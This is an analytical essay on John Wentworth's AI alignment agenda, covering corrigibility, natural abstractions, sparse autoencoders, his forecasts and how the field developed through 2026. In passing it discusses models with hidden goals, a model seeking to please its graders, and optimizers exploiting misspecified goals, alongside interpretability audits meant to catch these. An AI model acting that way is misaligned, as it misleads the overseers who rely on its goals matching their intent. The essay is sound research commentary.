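Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* gave Wentworth a more positive reason to be interested in corrigibility. In it, Yudkowsky suggests that corrigibility may have a simple core that does not depend on the details of human values. Aliens who wanted to build a corrigible AI might arrive at the same idea, as might an AI building another AI. The AI being built would reason as if it were incomplete and the people outside it might see mistakes that it could not. To decide how to behave, it could imagine that it was itself building an AI and was prone to error, and ask how it would want that AI to act.

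Wentworth thought MIRI should have started from this argument rather than from a list of requirements. Researchers still use the list, and Nayebi (2026) restates it as a definition of corrigibility. Arbital also warns, in a passage Wentworth did not quote, that it would be unnerving to rely on a version of the core principle that an AI has learned in training if nobody can state the principle precisely enough to check it. The AI might apply the principle quite differently once it became more intelligent.

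Wentworth now thought that corrigibility might be a real concept and that his reasons for ignoring it had been wrong, but the argument did not persuade him to adopt it as his target. He now thought researchers should find out which targets an AI's internal language can naturally express. The candidates included human values, corrigibility, imitation of humans, and "Do What I Mean", under which an AI carries out instructions as the speaker intended. He considered this partly a mathematical question, since a robust mathematical definition would show that a concept is natural, and partly an empirical one about what trained networks contain.

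In a comment elsewhere, Wentworth gave practical arguments for corrigibility. Designers might not have to get corrigibility exactly right, because they could correct their mistakes afterwards. And if it has a simple mathematical form, researchers could check more easily than with human values that they had found the right concept inside an AI.

This change tied his plan more closely to the convergence on interpretability he was predicting. In 2021 he had chosen a target by argument, but now both that choice and Retarget the Search would have to wait for interpretability that could show what concepts an AI has.

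### Why his daily work stayed the same

Wentworth wrote that broadening the target had not changed his day-to-day research. He had explained why in October 2022, in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*. A student who wants to become a doctor can follow known steps, but someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not, because nobody had built one and the existing theories did not work. For such cases, Wentworth advises working on "robust bottlenecks", meaning subproblems that would obstruct many different plans.

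In 1940 that would have meant learning to build prototypes quickly, even from strange materials, and finding ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them. When a result looked weird, the inventor would first work out how to reproduce it. This might have revealed how important very pure silicon was, which nobody could have planned for beforehand. On this view, a plan is only a prediction of the most likely route.

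Wentworth saw abstraction as the bottleneck, and he cited the fact that Christiano and Garrabrant had arrived at the same problem as evidence that the bottleneck was robust. Whether designers want an AI to aim at human values or at corrigibility, they must be able to identify a concept inside it. The new target therefore changed his priorities only a little. He cared slightly less about what type of thing human values are, and slightly more about the designs and algorithms that would pursue them.

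This is a sensible way to work in an unpredictable field, but it also protects the research agenda from criticism. If abstraction is a bottleneck for every plan, the failure of any one plan gives no reason to stop working on abstraction. The approach needs a separate test of whether that work is succeeding, and the algorithms Wentworth had promised for 2022 would have been one.

### Which targets would an AI find natural?

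A commenter under *The Plan – 2022 Update* thought Yudkowsky's argument that corrigibility has a simple core was circular. If corrigibility is not a natural concept, an AI that builds another AI will not use it, and will instead teach the new AI its values or do something even more direct. The only examples of corrigibility will then be human ones, so AIs will have no reason to learn the concept. Another commenter replied that the question "what is the best successor I could build?" is natural for any agent, whatever the answer. Even if so, the answer could easily be value learning. An AI might be able to copy its goals straight into its successor, which people cannot do, so it may never need corrigibility.

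Another reader argued for "Do What I Mean" as an alignment target. Someone who gives an order compresses a detailed wish into a few words, and the AI has to expand them into what the speaker meant. The reader argued that any advanced agent probably has the necessary concepts already, because it constantly translates high-level descriptions into detailed ones. Aligning an AI and interpreting it would then be the same translation problem. Wentworth basically accepted this but replied that it left open how safe a target "Do What I Mean" is.

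*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* says this target differs from value learning because the AI learns what people tend to mean by what they say, rather than what they want overall. According to *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*, specifying whose instructions an AI should follow is far simpler than specifying human flourishing for all time, and a more capable AI will be better at noticing when it should ask for clarification. According to the same post, though, the outcome depends on how well the designers instill the goal and on who gives the instructions. The post's arguments suggest that the target is easier to reach, but they don't settle Wentworth's question about safety.

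The worry about borderline cases applies to every alignment target. If it is right, natural concepts could exist and still be useless for alignment. Wentworth's reply about clusters explains how an AI can have a good concept without a sharp definition, but not how the AI should decide whether to treat a palm as a tree. Corrigibility might help if people could correct the AI's mistakes in borderline cases and the AI's concept of accepting correction did not fail in its own borderline cases.

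A commenter under the 2025 update went further and argued that some human values are not natural concepts for an AI. Minds may converge on "tree" because trees exist in the world, but love, humor and probably consciousness depend on how human minds work. Copying these concepts into an AI would not be enough, because the way people revise their values as they learn and reflect also depends on their kind of mind. The AI would need to aim at what people would want after such reflection. The commenter doubted that an AI would learn that concept unless somebody taught it, and could not see how anyone would then make it the AI's goal.

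Yudkowsky had made a related argument in 2024. He expected an AI's concepts to resemble human ones for things like electrons, but to differ most where a concept depends on the mind that uses it. He counted both human values and corrigibility among those concepts. Wentworth replied that an AI could still need such concepts to predict people, even if it never applied them to itself. He also doubted that corrigibility depends on the user's mind, because it might be possible to describe what an AI would do when building another AI under the risk of error without mentioning the builder's thoughts.

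His reply about prediction is plausible, since people act on their values and an AI that ignored those values would often predict people badly. But an AI could predict everyday behavior well with a concept of human values that covers only the situations people have faced. Designers would need the concept to remain accurate in a world that a powerful AI had transformed, and finding it inside a network would not show that it would.

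## Did the field converge as the update predicted?

The field mostly did not converge as the update predicted. Interpretability became one of the largest areas of alignment research, but not the field's main work, and few of its researchers adopted Wentworth's view of the problem. His main forecasts from 2021 to 2024 have fared as follows.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
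| The field works primarily on decoding networks' internal language (40%) | 2022 | December 2024 | Did not happen |
| Interpretability researchers adopt his framing | 2022 | "Relatively quickly" | A small minority did |
| Proposals move away from convoluted training schemes | 2022 | As the shift occurs | Training is still the main method |
| More debate about which targets a network can naturally express | 2022 | As the shift occurs | Developers mostly write targets in English |
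| Alignment has a paradigm | 2021 | About December 2026 | Partial at best |
| An AI winter, if reasoning models prove overhyped | 2024 | About the end of 2025 | No winter |
| AGI (median) | 2021 | 2031–2036 | Not yet due |

Wentworth's 40% was a respectable forecast. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Wentworth scores 0.4² = 0.16, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The field's failure to converge hurt his plan more than his record as a forecaster, because he had written in *The Plan − 2022 Update* that this kind of paradigm formation was exactly why the plan was so optimistic.

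### Where the researchers went

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work full-time on each research agenda. The estimates are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the figures describe the year after the period covered by Wentworth's prediction.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting a model's behavior through training) | Over 500 |
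| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |

The 14 agendas that Arb files under interpretability have between 380 and 930 people in total, probably with some double counting. Iterative alignment alone could have as many, and hundreds more people work on safeguards, training data and monitoring, so interpretability was probably a minority of the field even in 2025.

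Far fewer people shared Wentworth's framing. A generous count would be about 30 to 140 people. It would include those who study natural abstractions, the geometry of networks' representations, or how structure forms during training, and those who try to match parts of a network to a simple causal model.

The theorists' convergence held up better, though on a tiny scale. Arb's entry on natural abstractions includes a paper by Garrabrant and several others on causality between levels of abstraction, so he did eventually publish on the shared problem. The entry also includes Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, called condensation. Arb lists Christiano under the extraction of latent knowledge.

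Wentworth's two forecasts about alignment proposals depended on the larger shift, so strictly speaking they never applied. Developers did the opposite anyway. They write detailed descriptions in ordinary language of the values and rules a model should follow, then train the model on them without first checking which targets its internal language can express.

### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of units

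Wentworth himself had moved toward interpretability by the end of 2023. The first step in *The Plan − 2023 Version* was to clear up enough confusion about agency and abstraction to do interpretability "that works and generalizes robustly". But he thought researchers were making a basic mistake, and his objection was that "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology".

Wentworth gives the example of a manager who splits a project between a team that piles up rocks and a team that tests widgets, and tells them to consult each other only about office space. A widget tester proposes removing all the rocks and installing a machine that shakes the whole building. Neither idea affects office space, so the manager approves both. The project had natural divisions, but the manager had chosen different ones. Wentworth thought researchers make the same error when they decide that single neurons, or directions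 in a network's activity, are the units in which it stores concepts. These units usually respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Wentworth took this to mean that somebody had guessed the wrong units, whereas many people conclude that networks are hopelessly complicated.

The most popular attempt to find better units was the sparse autoencoder. A network's state at one point in its computation is a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds x from a few of them:

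x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, where most of the weights a are zero

Researchers name each direction based on which inputs give it a large weight. They hope each direction stands for one concept, so that they can find the one for deception, for example. Arb lists 44 outputs on sparse coding for 2025 and eight on natural abstractions.

Here the directions are learned from data, but researchers still choose the format, a weighted sum of a few directions. Several results that Arb Research lists suggest that this matters. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so at most one of these sets can be the set the network itself uses. Patrick Leask and colleagues found that the method does not find canonical units, and another critique reported that it can "interpret" transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.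 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on practical tasks in 2025 and gave the method lower priority. However, Dana Arad and colleagues found that the features are good for steering a model's behavior if the right ones are selected.

These results fit Wentworth's complaint well, though they don't show that his alternative would do better. At the end of 2024 he wrote that sparse features are a pattern that comes up a lot in the world, but probably far from the only one that matters.

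In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind drew a different lesson. They proposed to work directly on concrete safety problems with lightweight tools and to judge progress on proxy tasks, rather than aim for a complete account of a network. This is close to the iteration on proxies that Wentworth argued against in 2021. A pragmatist can answer that a tool that exposes a model's hidden goal is useful even if nobody knows the network's true units.

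### Was plain English nearly useless?

The update's sharpest claim was that bare English labels for parts of a network are approximately useless. The leading tools now produce descriptions much like those labels. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from 2026, translate a network's activations into plain English, and laboratories use such tools to audit models for hidden problems.

On one reading, Wentworth was wrong. Suppose a tool reports that a model is thinking about how to please its graders. An auditor can follow up on that lead by testing the model's behavior or searching its training data. The description only has to be right often enough to be worth checking, and nobody has to define "please" mathematically.

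The other reading is that audits are an easier test than the one he had in mind. By 2023 he had softened the claim and allowed that natural language might be the best way to represent human concepts. He wrote that a central problem would then be checking that the translation robustly matches what a person takes the words to mean. Autoencoders learn to compress an input and then rebuild it. If the compressed form is English, a good reconstruction shows that the words carry the information, but the part that rebuilds the input might still use the words differently from how a person understands them.

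Wentworth cares about this because of how errors in a goal affect what an optimizer does. Let U be what people want and V the goal somebody gives an AI. If V is within some small ε of U in every possible situation, the outcome that V ranks highest is within 2ε of the best one by U, because V's score can be at most ε too high for the first outcome and at most ε too low for the second. But if V is accurate in familiar situations and badly wrong in others, an optimizer tends to end up in the situations where V is wrong. For example, a Soviet factory judged by the number of nails it makes will produce heaps of thumbtacks.

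If an English description passes an audit, it was accurate in the situations the auditors examined. That accuracy makes it useful for finding problems, so "approximately useless" was too strong. But it does not make the description safe to install as an AI's goal, as Retarget the Search would require, so the 2023 version of the objection still applies to that use.

### Why Wentworth gave up on a paradigm

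On 26 December 2024, as his forecast window closed, Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay he called a postmortem. In it, he described his hope that the field would soon acquire a paradigm as "basically dead". He granted that there had been some paradigm formation, but he thought most researchers were like the drunk in the joke who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

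He explained this partly by selection. Suppose one newcomer spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Another works on debate, a scheme in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills up with people doing whatever yields results. Wentworth also thought that people flinch from hard problems. A researcher notices that a tampered sensor removes the feedback that engineering relies on, briefly wonders how to manage without it, can't see where to begin, and returns to an easier problem.

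He blamed recruitment through student clubs. He wanted people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who in his experience see a way to start on the hard problems, and he wanted them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

This nearly reverses his 2022 reasoning. He had expected fast feedback from experiments to bring interpretability researchers round to his framing, but now thought the rewards for visible progress had drawn people away from the problems that matter.

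The essay got a mixed reception. One later reviewer wrote that the field, including its theoretical approaches, was growing every year, that Wentworth had misstated the technical background of trainees, and that much of what he called streetlighting was a sensible preference for tractable problems. Another reviewer found much of the essay insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could do great alignment work by following their curiosity. An organizer of ILIAD, the theory conference Wentworth had praised, called sparse autoencoders exciting and blanket dismissals silly. A commenter argued that theorists streetlight too, by working on tidy models that ignore how developers actually build AI.

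Wentworth conceded that, under his selection model, the easy problems might happen to be the right ones. The model explains why a kind of work spreads but doesn't show whether it is worth doing. He relied on earlier arguments against particular approaches to judge that, so the essay will mainly persuade people who already accept those arguments.

### The image editor, and the argument over text

Wentworth's own attempt at practical work had gone badly that year. From late 2023, he and David Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor. They looked inside a standard image-generating network for natural latents, which are variables that meet their two conditions of mediation and redundancy. Users could then edit these variables directly, and the changes should feel natural because the variables would match human concepts. At each step they tried the easiest and crudest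 method, hoping that it would work or that its failure would teach them something. It did not work very well, and they learned little. They came to regard the project as a pretty major mistake.

Wentworth now explained that his successful 2022 experiment with "local" abstractions had used a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and that the new results were about as good. But in 2022 he had been content to move anything in the image in any natural way, whereas the editor was supposed to do things like move one person's head.

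He still thought images were the right subject and called the field's focus on language models a mistake. He cares about physical things such as trees and people, and a word is already a high-level summary of them. A researcher who finds a statistical link between "human" and "dog" in a language model must work out what it implies about actual humans and dogs. With an image network, the researcher has to understand the lower-level patterns first, which are much closer to the physical objects.

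Other researchers objected that an image is a messy grid of colored dots that records a three-dimensional scene from one angle, while text is clean, compressed and already close to the concepts people use. Wentworth replied that the step from the world to the concept is what needs explaining, and that text skips it. Another researcher argued that the choice between images and text hardly matters yet. Interpretability researchers are still asking how networks become modular or how they learn within a single prompt, and the answers should be much the same whatever the training data. Wentworth thought this illustrated the problem, because the field was studying what goes on inside networks without connecting it to anything outside them.

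Each position seems reasonable for a different purpose. Text is a poor place to start for a theory of how minds form the concept of a dog. But an auditor has to examine the systems companies deploy, and most of those are language models.

By the end of December 2024, Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome definitely below 50%. He and Lorell estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to be on track, and they planned to do more of the work themselves. He thought such a gain was possible because working with Lorell had already roughly tripled his output.

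### What was still missing in 2025

A year later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell described natural latents as a major foothold and said their main task was to find the next one. Their theory explains a good deal about which information must pass between distant parts of a system, but much less about how to represent that information, and little about the laws that connect the variables, such as the gas laws. It also doesn't explain how to fill in realistic small-scale detail once that information is known.

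They also asked why so many technical descriptions, from electronic circuits to dependency charts, use boxes joined by lines. A commenter suggested that people draw only the diagrams they can follow. Nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need far too many arrows. If that is right, the format reflects the limits of human minds, and an AI might not share it.

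On the network side, they thought singular learning theory, or something like it, was probably a necessary foundation. This theory relates what a network learns to the geometry of its good solutions. One commenter objected that its basic form describes a learner that considers every possible setting of the network, while real training takes small steps from the current setting. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all of them are in place. Finding it by small steps would take time on the order of e^(1000c), for some constant c, so training would never find it. If the network can learn the parts in useful chunks of at most 50, the time falls to the order of e^(50c). What a network learns would therefore depend on the path training takes as well as on which solutions are good. The commenter had not worked this out rigorously, but if it is right, a theory of which concepts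 networks share would have to account for that path too.

Another critic thought Wentworth and Lorell had gone too quickly from a few examples to a general theory, and had lumped together things as different as a particular tree and the category "tree". The critic recommended studying many individual words closely before generalizing.

Wentworth's 2021 prediction of a paradigm reaches its deadline this month. *The Plan* also has a weaker version, in which he has a workable paradigm of his own, but even that looked some way off at the end of 2025. He had privately allowed three years for the core theory, and a year after that time ran out, he still called the search for the next foothold wide open and very exploratory. Interpretability has a better claim to a paradigm, since by 2025 it had widely used tools and shared benchmarks for comparing them. But its most popular tool was in doubt, and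 researchers disagreed about whether to aim for a complete understanding of networks at all.

### Reasoning models and the missing winter

By the end of 2024, AI companies had reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Wentworth made two forecasts, depending on whether the excitement about these models was justified. His median guess, held without much confidence, was that it was very overblown. In that case, he thought AGI was still about ten years away and required another advance as big as the transformer, and another AI winter (a collapse of interest in the technology) was likely within a year or so. If the excitement was justified, he thought models that could broadly improve themselves were two to three years away.

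No AI winter came in 2025 or 2026, and some forecasters sharply shortened their timelines. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software from late 2029 to mid-2028.

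People still disagree about how much this evidence proves. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) finds it less decisive than it first looks, because models struggle with complex real-world work, such as running a café and shop. But this objection concerns how soon AGI will arrive. Wentworth had expected a winter if reasoning models were overhyped, so the absence of one is evidence against the scenario he favored. The faster scenario runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 and is too recent to judge.

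Reasoning models somewhat resemble the conversing GPT-style systems to which Wentworth gave a 5–10% chance in 2022. In December 2024, he described a much larger reasoning model as effectively simulating a whole society in conversation. He gave this as a reason to doubt that interpretability results from the models of the time would stay relevant, because the link between a model's words and its effects on the world would have changed so much.

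Mid-2028 is about 18 months away, and Wentworth had planned to change strategy when AGI was roughly that close. An AI that replaces programmers is not necessarily AGI, but anyone who accepts that forecast should think the switch could come soon, before the theory reaches its next milestone. In the 2025 update, Wentworth and Lorell planned to keep working on foundations until very late. They expected to hand some of the research to AI if time ran short, and thought the main limit would then be whether people understood alignment well enough to tell real progress from slop.
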